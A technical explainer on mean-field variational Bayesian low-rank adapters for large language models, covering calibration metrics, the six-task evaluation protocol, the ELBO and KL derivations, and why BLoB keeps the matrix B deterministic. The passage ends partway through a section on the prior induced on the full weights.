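# Mean-field variational Bayesian adapters and what they add to predictive uncertainty in large models

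## Adapters, overconfidence and how calibration is measured

A mean-field variational Bayesian adapter is a small trainable add-on to a large neural network. Each weight in the adapter has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with its own mean and variance, instead of a single value. "Variational" means that an optimiser fits these Gaussians to approximate a distribution too complicated to compute, and "mean-field" means that the approximation treats the weights as independent of one another. Researchers build such adapters to get more trustworthy probabilities from a fine-tuned model. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset often leaves a model overconfident, for example assigning 99% probability to answers that are right perhaps 70% of the time.

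A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a very large body of general text, which sets the values of its billions of weights. Fine-tuning continues training from those values on a much smaller set of examples from one task, each pairing an input with the wanted output. At each step, the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the wanted output.

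### The low-rank adapter

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights produces a new model as large as the original. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, that means storing about 350 gigabytes per task. To reduce storage, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction alongside them.

Take one layer of the network, which multiplies an input vector h by a weight matrix W₀. With a LoRA adapter the output becomes

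z = W₀h + BAh

Here W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r, and A is r × n, where r is the rank of the adapter. A maps the input to r numbers and B maps those numbers to the m outputs, so the correction can change the output along at most r directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes needed for a new task are low-rank, and their adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on several language models, including GPT-3.

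An attention layer in Llama-2-7B, Meta's open-weight model with seven billion weights, has m = n = 4096, so W₀ holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 frozen numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 8 × 4096 = 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 trainable numbers in total, one for every 256 frozen ones. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly six million trainable values for the whole model. Training also takes less memory, because common optimisers keep two running averages for every weight they train and none for frozen weights. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the saved file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

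Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. Only B changes on the first step, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and is therefore zero. In practice, implementations also multiply BA by a fixed factor α/r, which the formula above omits. With the common settings α = 16 and r = 8, this factor is 2.

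### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration error

On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option. Its answer is the option with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly, whatever its confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time has the same accuracy whether its confidence in its answers is 71% or 99.9%.

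Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option, averaged over the test questions. A question contributes 0.11 if the model gave the correct option 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. One confident mistake at 1% therefore adds about as much to the total as 44 correct answers at 90%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) cites the standard result that expected NLL is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a change in NLL alone does not show which of the two has improved.

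Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated model gets about 80 right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. It sorts the test answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

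ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m (no relation to the adapter matrix B) and n is the number of test answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the answers fall into three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
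| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.095 |

The ECE is 0.14, or 14%. Because the model is overconfident in every bin where it is miscalibrated, the ECE equals its average confidence (81%) minus its accuracy (67%). Real evaluations use more bins, typically 15 of equal width.

ECE can miss calibration errors because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the scores are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the true frequency is 0.5. The average score is right, so the bin contributes no error, although every score is off by 0.15. For this reason, fixed bins give only a lower bound on the true calibration error, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes. The usual form of ECE also uses only the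 probability of the chosen answer and ignores how the model spreads the rest over the other options.

A useless model can have a perfect ECE. If two options are equally common and the model always assigns 50% to each, its confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its ECE is zero. The problem does show up in its NLL, which stays at 0.69 per question.

Small test sets also make ECE noisy, because they are likely to leave some bins with few answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that such bins give very unstable gaps between confidence and accuracy. One test set that adapter researchers use has only 299 questions with four options each. Confidence cannot fall below 25% there, so the lowest three of 15 bins stay empty. Even if the answers spread evenly over the other twelve, the accuracy of a 25-answer bin would have a standard error of nearly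 nine percentage points. ECE can also jump when a tiny change in confidence moves answers across a bin boundary, though this may matter less than it seems. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary binned ECE with a smoothed version on pretrained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. ECE remains usable alongside NLL, but differences of a point or two on a small test set deserve little weight.

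### The six-task protocol

Most published tests of Bayesian adapters use the set-up that Yang and colleagues introduced with Laplace-LoRA, their method for fitting a Gaussian around an adapter after ordinary training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on six question-answering tasks, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples, because good calibration is hardest to achieve on small datasets. The last column below is calculated from their batch size of four and the 5,000 training steps after which they compared methods.

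| Task | Question type | Options | Training examples (rounded) | Passes over the data in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | Common-sense sentence completion | 2 | 640 | 31 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 4 | 1,120 | 18 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 4 | 2,250 | 9 |
| Winogrande-medium | Common-sense sentence completion | 2 | 2,560 | 8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 4 | 4,960 | 4 |
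| BoolQ | True or false, given a passage | 2 | 9,430 | 2 |

In these tests, each prompt presents the question and, except in BoolQ, the lettered options. The model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The evaluators take the scores for A, B, C and D (or for True and False) and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Training raises the probability of the correct token. One pass through the network gives a complete probability distribution over the answers, so accuracy, NLL and ECE take little computation. Because the model writes no text, the tests do not assess free-form answers. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the reference mean-field method, lists text generation among the things its experiments leave open.

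Yang and colleagues tested on the public validation questions and trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while Wang and colleagues used twice that rate. Their results for the same plain baseline therefore differ, for instance an ECE of 16.1% against 12.6% on OpenBookQA, so it is safer to compare methods within a paper than across papers.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious complaint in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for Bayesian adapters on text and images. They found that fine-tuning teaches a recent model almost nothing on several of the six tasks. In their example, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, but on Winogrande-small it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%. When the pretrained model can already answer the questions, the protocol mostly measures how well a method corrects the model's confidence, and hardly measures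 how well it learns under uncertainty. The paper also notes that most evaluations use models with seven or eight billion weights.

### Why a small dataset produces overconfidence

Yang and colleagues observe that large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, and that overconfidence starts with fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues described the likely mechanism years earlier, in image and document classifiers. Training minimises NLL on the training examples. Once the model gets nearly all of those right, the only way to lower the loss further is to raise its confidence in them. With two options, a correct answer that leads by 2 on the logit scale has a confidence of 88% and a loss of 0.13; a lead of 4 gives 98% and 0.018; a lead of 8 gives 99.97% and 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so the optimiser keeps increasing the lead. The larger leads carry over to new questions, on which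 the model is often wrong.

Overconfidence need not reduce accuracy, which makes it easy to miss. In one of Guo and colleagues' networks, trained to sort images into 100 classes, the NLL on test images got worse late in training while the error rate improved from 29% to 27%. They found that larger networks and weaker regularisation went with worse calibration, but did not claim to have proven a cause.

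Overconfidence develops faster on small datasets, because a fixed number of training steps means more passes over the same examples. In Wang and colleagues' results for plain LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy on Winogrande-small after about 31 passes was 69.0% and ECE was 29.8%, which implies an average confidence close to 99%. The NLL was 3.17, more than four times the score of a model that always assigns 50% to both options. On BoolQ, after about two passes, the ECE was only 3.2%.

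A second run of the experiment used five passes on every task. Winogrande-small improved to an ECE of 19.6% and an NLL of 0.82 at almost unchanged accuracy, while BoolQ, which got more passes than before, worsened to an ECE of 9.7%. The second run also used twice the learning rate, so the number of passes may not explain all of the change. Repetition nevertheless appears to cause a good part of the miscalibration. Dataset size also matters, since at equal passes Winogrande-small, with 640 examples, still had about twice the ECE of BoolQ, with 9,430. Stopping early therefore helps, but it is hard to tell when to stop without held-out data.

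### Averaging over weights

A few hundred examples cannot pin down six million adapter weights. Many different settings fit the training data about equally well and disagree on new questions, and ordinary training returns one of them with no trace of the others. The Bayesian remedy is to keep them all and average their predictions. Writing θ for the adapter weights and D for the fine-tuning data, the probability of answer y to question x is

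P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ

P(y | x, θ) is the model's prediction with adapter weights θ. P(θ | D) is the posterior, the probability of those weights given the data. It comes from Bayes' rule, which combines a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, with how well each setting of the weights explains the data. The pretrained weights W₀ are fixed, so the average accounts for uncertainty about the adapter but not about the rest of the model.

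Suppose three settings of the weights are equally plausible and give option A probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10 on a new question. A model trained to the first setting would give A a probability of 0.99, while the average over all three is 0.68. On a question where the settings agree, averaging changes almost nothing. For a large network, the average over all possible settings is an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so practical methods draw N samples of the weights, often ten, from an approximate posterior. The variational approach obtains this posterior by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

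Comparing the sampled settings behind this average separates two kinds of uncertainty that look the same in a single probability. Weight uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which weights are right, and more data reduces it. Label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the task itself. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) identifies human labels as a common source, since annotators make mistakes and some questions are ambiguous. If every sampled setting gives option A a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty comes from the question itself, and more examples will not reduce it. If half of them give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but the uncertainty is about the weights, and more data could show which settings are right.

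A single trained model can represent label noise, because its softmax output can settle at 0.5, but it cannot represent how its predictions differ from those of parameter settings that training discarded. This limitation matters most away from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with a model that learns a sine curve only from inputs between −π and π. Its predictions go wrong outside that range, where a useful uncertainty estimate widens.

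### The standard comparators

Papers on Bayesian adapters compare their methods with a handful of simpler ones.

Plain LoRA fine-tuning is a form of maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). It searches for the adapter weights that make the training answers most probable and returns one value per weight.

Maximum a posteriori estimation (MAP) adds weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and corresponds to a zero-mean Gaussian prior. It also returns a single value per weight. Wang and colleagues set the decay to 0.00001 and Samplawski and colleagues set it to 0.01, while the "MAP" baseline of Yang and colleagues is ordinary fine-tuning with no weight decay.

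Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's connections at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at test time, runs the same question through the model several times and averages the probabilities. It usually uses a 10% dropout rate and ten passes. Its theoretical justification is that the random switching can be interpreted as a crude approximation to sampling from the posterior.

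A deep ensemble trains several adapters independently from different random seeds and averages their outputs. The training compute and storage it needs grow with the number of adapters. Yang and colleagues used three in their experiments, as did Wang and colleagues, while Samplawski and colleagues used ten.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out examples, and leaves the trained weights unchanged. With two options and a logit lead of 4, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. The order of the options doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found this the most effective correction on most of their datasets. However, it applies the same T to every question, familiar or unfamiliar, and it needs labelled examples that were not used in training. Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of each training set for this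 purpose, which is 128 of the 640 examples in Winogrande-small.

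## The variational objective for an adapter

Plain fine-tuning only maximizes the probability of the training answers. The objective for a variational adapter has a second term, which grows as the fitted distribution moves away from the prior.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution over weights from the same gradients that backpropagation computes in ordinary training. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had proposed the underlying idea in 1993, and Alex Graves had scaled it up in 2011. Blundell and colleagues made the gradients unbiased and allowed priors other than Gaussians. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their networks classified about as well as networks trained with dropout. Wang and colleagues later applied the method to adapters in BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation). They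 put the distribution only on the matrix A and trained B as an ordinary matrix, mainly because noise in both factors makes early training unstable.

### Fitting a distribution to the posterior

Write M_ij for the mean and Ω_ij for the standard deviation of the entry in row i and column j of A. The approximate posterior is

q(A) = ∏ᵢⱼ N(A_ij ; M_ij, Ω_ij²)

The mean-field assumption is that q is a product of one distribution per entry. For one 8 × 4096 matrix, q has 32,768 means and 32,768 standard deviations. A Gaussian that also had a covariance for every pair of entries would need more than 500 million numbers. The prior P(A) is also a product, with N(0, 1) for every entry.

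Hold B fixed for the moment. Bayes' rule gives the true posterior as

P(A | D) = P(D | A) P(A) / P(D)

The likelihood, P(D | A), is the product over the training questions of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The evidence, P(D), is the average of that likelihood over settings of A drawn from the prior, which is another integral that nobody can compute for a large network.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

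KL[q ‖ p] = E_q[log q(A) − log p(A)]

E_q is the average over draws of A from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Variational inference looks for the q with the smallest divergence from the true posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition gives

KL[q ‖ P(A | D)] = E_q[log q(A) − log P(A) − log P(D | A)] + log P(D)

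The first two terms inside the average make up the divergence of q from the prior. Rearranging gives

log P(D) = ELBO(q) + KL[q ‖ P(A | D)]

ELBO(q) = E_q[log P(D | A)] − KL[q ‖ P(A)]

The left-hand side, log P(D), does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the true posterior by the same amount, as Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) point out in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*. Maximising the ELBO therefore fits q to the posterior without computing P(D). Because a divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed log P(D), hence the name "evidence lower bound".

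The first term of the ELBO is higher when weights sampled from q predict the training answers well. Maximizing it alone would push the standard deviations towards zero, since noise in the weights usually makes the training answers less probable, and the result would be plain fine-tuning. The second term, which Blundell and colleagues call the complexity cost, counteracts this.

Maximising the ELBO finds the best q among products of Gaussians, which can still be a poor match to the posterior. Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field q has the right means, but its standard deviations are only 0.44, and its ELBO is 0.83 nats below log P(D). The standard deviations are small because KL[q ‖ p] averages over draws from q, so it is much larger when q puts probability where the posterior has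 almost none than when q misses part of the posterior.

### The KL term in closed form

Since q and the prior are both products of Gaussians, the KL term is a sum over entries. For an entry with mean μ, standard deviation σ and prior N(0, 1), it is

KL per entry = ½ (σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The μ² part of the KL pulls the mean towards zero, just as weight decay does. The σ part is lowest at σ = 1 and grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so an ordinary adapter, with one exact value per weight, would have an infinite KL.

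If the prior has standard deviation σ_p instead of 1, the formula becomes

KL per entry = ½ ((σ² + μ²)/σ_p² − 1 − ln(σ²/σ_p²))

so only the ratios μ/σ_p and σ/σ_p matter. Wang and colleagues leave out the constants and write the sum as (‖M‖² + ‖Ω‖²)/(2σ_p²) − Σ ln Ω_ij. For a fixed σ_p this has the same gradients, but its value is no longer a divergence in nats.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the KL from random samples because it has no closed form under their preferred prior, a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Where a closed form did exist, they found that sampling worked equally well.

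### Gradients from a single random draw

Differentiating the KL formula gives μ for the mean and σ − 1/σ for the standard deviation. The likelihood term is harder to differentiate because it is an average over draws from q, and changing M or Ω changes q.

The standard solution is the reparameterisation trick, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) applied to models with random hidden variables. Draw a noise value ε_ij from N(0, 1) for each entry and set

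A_ij = M_ij + Ω_ij ε_ij

This A has exactly the distribution q. For a given ε, it is also an ordinary differentiable function of M and Ω, so the chain rule applies. Writing ℓ for the log-likelihood,

∂ℓ/∂M_ij = ∂ℓ/∂A_ij

∂ℓ/∂Ω_ij = ε_ij · ∂ℓ/∂A_ij

Plain fine-tuning already computes ∂ℓ/∂A_ij by backpropagation. The gradient for the mean is this derivative, and the gradient for the standard deviation is this derivative times the noise.

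Blundell and colleagues prove that these estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average over ε, but a single estimate can be noisy. For example, suppose the function is a², with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Its average is μ² + σ², so the true gradients are 2μ = 2 for μ and 2σ = 1 for σ. A draw of ε = 0.8 gives a = 1.4 and gradient estimates of 2.8 and 2.24. A draw of ε = −0.8 gives a = 0.6 and estimates of 1.2 and −0.96. Neither pair is close to the true gradients, and the second has the wrong sign for σ, but the errors average out over many steps. Wang and colleagues accordingly use a single draw per training step in all their BLoB experiments.

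Training also looks at only a few questions at a time. With N training examples and a batch of b, Kingma and colleagues estimate the likelihood term as

E_q[log P(D | A)] ≈ (N/b) Σₖ log P(yₖ | xₖ, A)

where the sum runs over the batch. This estimate is unbiased as well. With the 640 examples of Winogrande-small and a batch of four, the factor N/b is 160. Dividing the whole objective by 160 does not move its maximum and gives the usual form, in which each batch carries 1/160 of the KL. One training step then looks like this:

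1. Pick four questions and draw the noise ε.
2. Compute A = M + Ω ∘ ε, where ∘ multiplies entry by entry.
3. Run the model with the adapter BA and add up −log P(correct answer) over the four questions.
4. Add KL/160.
5. Backpropagate, and update M, Ω and B.

Deep-learning code usually averages the loss over the batch instead of summing it, so the correct factor on the KL is 1/640. Keeping 1/160 with an averaged loss would give the KL four times its weight under Bayes' rule.

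Kingma and colleagues show that sharing one noise draw across a batch correlates the errors of the different examples, so part of the gradient noise remains however large the batch is. BLoB gives each example slightly different noise to reduce this correlation.

### Two million uncertain weights and 640 questions

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so adapters on the query and value matrices of every layer include 64 matrices A of size 8 × 4096, with 2,097,152 entries in all. (Wang and colleagues also adapt the output layer, which adds one more matrix.) The table gives the KL of these entries from the prior N(0, 1) when every mean is zero.

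| Standard deviation σ | KL per entry (nats) | KL for one 8 × 4096 matrix | KL for 64 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.0004 | 13 | 840 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 10,400 | 670,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 59,200 | 3.8 million |
| 0.01 | 4.11 | 134,500 | 8.6 million |
| 0.001 | 6.41 | 210,000 | 13.4 million |

Training has to start with small standard deviations, because large noise would swamp the signal as soon as B moves away from zero. At σ = 0.01, an illustrative starting value from Wang and colleagues, the KL is 8.6 million nats. Their experiments start with standard deviations of about 0.002 and a prior scale of 0.2, which gives a similar KL per entry, about 4.2 nats.

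The data term is tiny compared with the starting KL. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats per question, or 444 nats over the 640 questions of Winogrande-small. A perfect model has a loss of zero, so training can gain at most 444 nats over guessing. A pretrained model that is confidently wrong starts from a higher loss. Samplawski and colleagues measured 1.66 nats per question on Winogrande-small before fine-tuning, which would be about 1,060 nats over 640 questions. The starting KL is 8,000 times as large as even that higher loss.

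Hinton and van Camp interpret the KL as the length of a message that describes the weights to someone who knows only the prior. On that reading, 8.6 million nats is about 1.5 megabytes, compared with 80 bytes for the 640 two-way answers.

#### What the optimum looks like

An argument from Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, puts a ceiling on the KL at the optimum. The best q must have an ELBO at least as high as that of any other candidate, including the prior itself, whose KL is zero. Therefore

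KL[q* ‖ P(A)] ≤ E_q*[log P(D | A)] − E_prior[log P(D | A)]

where q* is the best q. The right-hand side is the improvement in fit over the prior. It can grow with the number of training examples, but adding weights does not raise it in the same way.

For an adapter, an upper limit on the KL is easy to work out because training can also change B. Setting B to zero and q to the prior reproduces the pretrained model exactly with zero KL, so the KL at the optimum cannot exceed the pretrained model's total loss on the training set, which is between 444 and about 1,060 nats in this example. A KL of 444 nats averages 0.0002 nats per entry. If it were spread evenly over the standard deviations, every σ would be about 0.985. If it were concentrated in a few entries, about 108 of the 2.1 million could have σ = 0.01.

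The same conclusion follows from looking at a single weight. Near its peak, the log-likelihood as a function of one weight a is roughly a parabola, −½h(a − a₀)², where h measures how sharply the data constrain that weight. Maximising the ELBO then gives

σ² = 1/(1 + h)

A standard deviation of 0.01 requires h of about 10,000, which means moving this one weight by 0.01 lowers the log-likelihood of the whole training set by half a nat. The log-likelihood of a few hundred questions cannot be that sensitive to each of two million weights separately, so for most entries h is close to zero and σ returns to 1.

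The adapter can still learn something at this optimum, because B can shrink until the noise in A barely affects the output, but the KL term limits the ratio of signal to noise. Take a row of A in which every σ is 1 and the means form a vector of length c. Its KL is c²/2. For an input that points in the same direction as the means, the row's average output is c times its standard deviation, so a signal ten times the noise requires a KL of 50 nats. For an input with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the means, the same ratio requires c = 100 and a KL of 5,000 nats, which is more than the improvement in fit would offset. The optimum therefore allows little more than a few coarse corrections to the pretrained model.

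#### Evidence from other networks

Experiments on networks without adapters show how severe the underfitting can be. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, fine-tuned an image classifier with more than a million weights on 1,000 labelled photographs in ten classes. The q that maximised the ordinary ELBO classified 28.6% of the test images correctly. During training, the KL term shrank towards zero while the likelihood term did not visibly improve. When they multiplied the likelihood term by the number of weights divided by the number of examples, the resulting q classified 87.3% correctly.

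Their approximation was cruder than an adapter's because all the weights shared one standard deviation, but the cause is the same. For a regression model, they derived a similar formula to the one above, with h replaced by its average over all the weights. The total sensitivity of the data grows with the number of examples, so adding weights lowers the average and σ tends to the prior's value of 1.

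Coker and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks trained from scratch. As the layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field q converge to those of the prior. In one experiment, they trained networks on two points with targets −1 and +1, and above a width of about 1,000 the average prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of zero, the prior's average. The theorem requires activation functions that are symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, and they give a counterexample for other kinds. Their numerical bounds are also too loose to apply at ordinary widths. The theorem does not carry over to an adapter, which sits on top of a frozen pretrained network and has an unpenalised B, but the ceiling on the KL still applies.

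In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) studied how a network reduces its KL term in practice. They trained a network with 50 hidden units to predict house prices. In 39 of the units, the posterior for the outgoing weight concentrated at zero and the posteriors for all the incoming weights returned to the prior. When a unit has no effect on the output, its incoming weights can match the prior without worsening the fit. The same thing happened on simulated data when training began at the true weights, so a poor starting point did not cause this. A simpler approximation, with one fixed amount of noise on the weights, predicted as well or better on most of their datasets.

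An adapter can reach the same outcome more easily. Each of its eight rank directions consists of a row of A, with 4,096 entries, and a column of B. If the column goes to zero, the row can return to the prior, which removes about 16,800 nats of KL at σ = 0.01. BLoB has no KL term for B, so a zero column adds no KL, whereas holding an outgoing weight at zero did add KL in Trippe and Turner's networks.

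Practical methods therefore reduce the influence of the KL term in various ways. BLoB, for example, changes the term's weight during training. Multiplying the KL by 0.01 has the same effect on q as counting every training example 100 times.

### Reading the bound when training also changes B

With B written out, the objective is

ELBO(q, B) = E_q[log P(D | A, B)] − KL[q(A) ‖ P(A)]

B has no prior or distribution and does not appear in the KL term, so its gradient comes from the likelihood alone. *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025), a related method, places the distribution on a small matrix between B and A. It similarly trains both outer matrices on the likelihood term only, because this makes the gradients less noisy.

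The derivation of the bound still holds for any particular B, with P(D | B) in place of P(D):

ELBO(q, B) ≤ log P(D | B), where P(D | B) = ∫ P(D | A, B) P(A) dA

In this reading B is a hyperparameter, a quantity that defines the model and that training sets to a single value. Training raises the ELBO over q to fit q to the posterior of A for the current B, and over B to find a model under which the observed answers would have been more probable before training on them. Statisticians call this way of choosing B type-II maximum likelihood, or empirical Bayes.

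The role of B is easiest to see when the adapter changes a single weight. The weight change is w = b·a, and a has the prior N(0, 1), so w has the prior N(0, b²) and b sets the expected size of the change. If the data alone give an estimate of 3 for w, with a standard deviation of 1, the evidence is highest at b² = 3² − 1² = 8. The posterior mean of w is then 2.67, slightly closer to zero than the estimate from the data alone. If the estimate is 0.5 with the same standard deviation, the evidence is highest at b = 0, which switches the adapter off. Maximizing the evidence therefore removes a change that the data cannot distinguish from zero, without a hand-set threshold.

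This protection is weaker in a real adapter, partly because there are many more hyperparameters. Harvey and colleagues use the method to set two, whereas here every entry of B is one. B has as many entries as A in these layers, about two million across the 64 adapters, and no penalty of its own, so it can fit quirks of 640 questions much as plain fine-tuning does. The noise in A limits this somewhat, since B has to work for many different draws of A.

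The second is that training raises the bound rather than the evidence itself. For a given q, the ELBO equals log P(D | B) minus the divergence of q from the true posterior of A. A change to B can therefore raise the ELBO by making the posterior easier for a mean-field q to match, even if the evidence falls. At B = 0, q can match the posterior exactly, because the likelihood does not depend on A and the posterior is the prior. This pulls B towards zero. Trippe and Turner trace overpruning to the same known bias. Harvey and colleagues report disagreement over how much this matters in general: David Blei and co-authors warn that theory does not justify choosing models by a bound, while Badr-Eddine Chérief-Abdellatif has proved guarantees for doing so.

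Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's parameters from the bound, and got worse results. They explain that a prior has far fewer parameters than a posterior, so it quickly adapts to the poor initial weights and then keeps the posterior close to them. This could easily happen with σ_p. Harvey and colleagues give the best prior variance as the average of σ² + μ² over the weights. With σ = 0.01 and BLoB's random initial means, that sets σ_p to about 0.024 and cuts the KL from 4.1 to 0.9 nats per entry before the adapter has learned anything. BLoB avoids this by keeping σ_p fixed. Blundell and colleagues' explanation applies less directly to B, which has as many entries as A has means, so its size gives it no reason to adapt faster than they do.

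Treating B as a hyperparameter also means that predictions average over many draws of A but use a single value of B, so they leave out uncertainty about B.

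## Which matrix is random, and what the prior implies for the full weights

BLoB keeps B deterministic because LoRA training starts with B at zero. Noise in A therefore has no effect at first, whereas noise in B would affect the output from the first step.

### Why a random B destabilises training

Suppose every entry of B had its own Gaussian, with mean b and standard deviation S, alongside the Gaussians on A. The change to the full weight in row i and column j is a sum of r products, Σₖ Bᵢₖ Aₖⱼ, and its variance is

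Var = Σₖ (bᵢₖ² Ωₖⱼ² + Sᵢₖ² Mₖⱼ² + Sᵢₖ² Ωₖⱼ²)

Every b starts at zero, so the variance is zero if S is zero and positive otherwise. The average change is still zero, so the average model is still the pretrained one, but each training step uses a single draw. Wang and colleagues point out that estimating the average accurately would take an impractical number of draws. The noise in an average of K draws falls as 1/√K, so reducing it tenfold would take 100 forward and backward passes per step.

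The noise also disturbs the gradient for A, which contains Bᵀ as a factor. If B is pure noise, that gradient points in a random direction at each step, and the means of A wander until the means of B are large enough to outweigh the noise.

A rough calculation suggests that the trouble comes less from the initial noise than from its growth. A 4096 × 4096 matrix roughly preserves the length of a random input if its entries have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and pretrained weights in such layers are typically about that size. If both factors had BLoB's initial standard deviation of about 0.002, each full weight would carry noise of about 0.00025 (including the usual multiplier α/r = 2), which is under 2% of a typical weight. The KL term then pushes the standard deviations up towards the prior's. If both factors reached 0.2, the noise per weight would be 0.23, about 15 times a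 typical weight. The same growth in A alone does little harm while B is small. Growth in both factors is probably why the loss became undefined on every dataset when Wang and colleagues gave B the same starting noise and prior as A.

BLoB therefore fixes the standard deviations of B at zero throughout training. This also saves memory, because learning standard deviations for A alone adds 50% to the plain adapter's trainable values, while learning them for both matrices would add 100%.

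### The Gaussian on the full weight matrix

With B fixed, column j of the full matrix W depends only on column j of A:

wⱼ = w₀ⱼ + B aⱼ

A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so

wⱼ ~ N(w₀ⱼ + B mⱼ, B diag(Ωⱼ²) Bᵀ)

where mⱼ and Ωⱼ are the means and standard deviations in column j of A. The full matrix therefore has mean W₀ + BM. Its covariance is block-diagonal, with one m × m block for each of the n columns and zeros elsewhere. Within a block, the covariance of two weights is

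Cov(Wᵢⱼ, Wᵢ′ⱼ) = Σₖ Bᵢₖ Bᵢ′ₖ Ωₖⱼ²

The mean-field assumption applies to A but does not carry over to W. Weights in the same column of W, which all multiply the same input feature, are correlated, while weights in different columns are independent.

Each block is also singular, so its variance is zero in some directions. For example, suppose a matrix with two outputs has a rank-1 adapter with B = (1, 2)ᵀ, and one entry of A has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two weights in the corresponding column have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 and a correlation of 1, so twice the first weight minus the second is the same in every draw. In an attention layer of Llama-2-7B, each block is 4096 × 4096 but has a rank of at most 8, so the posterior has zero variance in at least 4,088 of the 4,096 directions in each column.

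Wang and colleagues considered adding a small independent variance to every weight, as earlier work on low-rank Gaussians did. This would remove the singularity, but they rejected it because each draw would need as many random numbers as the full matrix has entries, 16.8 million per layer instead of 32,768.

The same restriction applies to the layer's output. As *BaLoRA* (2026) notes for a related method, a fixed B makes the output for a given input exactly Gaussian. For an input h, its covariance is B diag(s) Bᵀ, where sₖ = Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ² hⱼ². Row k of A determines which inputs activate direction k, and column k of B determines what the layer adds to its output when they do. Because only A is random, BLoB represents uncertainty about which inputs activate each direction, but not about what the layer then adds.

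If all the standard deviations equal the same σ, then sₖ = σ²‖h‖², which depends only on the length of the input. Such a layer adds the same amount of noise to a familiar input as to an unfamiliar one of equal length. The noise itself can be larger in unfamiliar directions only if the standard deviations differ from entry to entry, but the previous section showed that, on a small dataset, the full KL term returns almost all of them to the prior's value.

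### A prior that moves with B

The prior on A likewise induces a prior on W. If every entry of A has the prior N(0, σ_p²), column j of W has the prior

wⱼ ~ N(w₀ⱼ, σ_p² BBᵀ)

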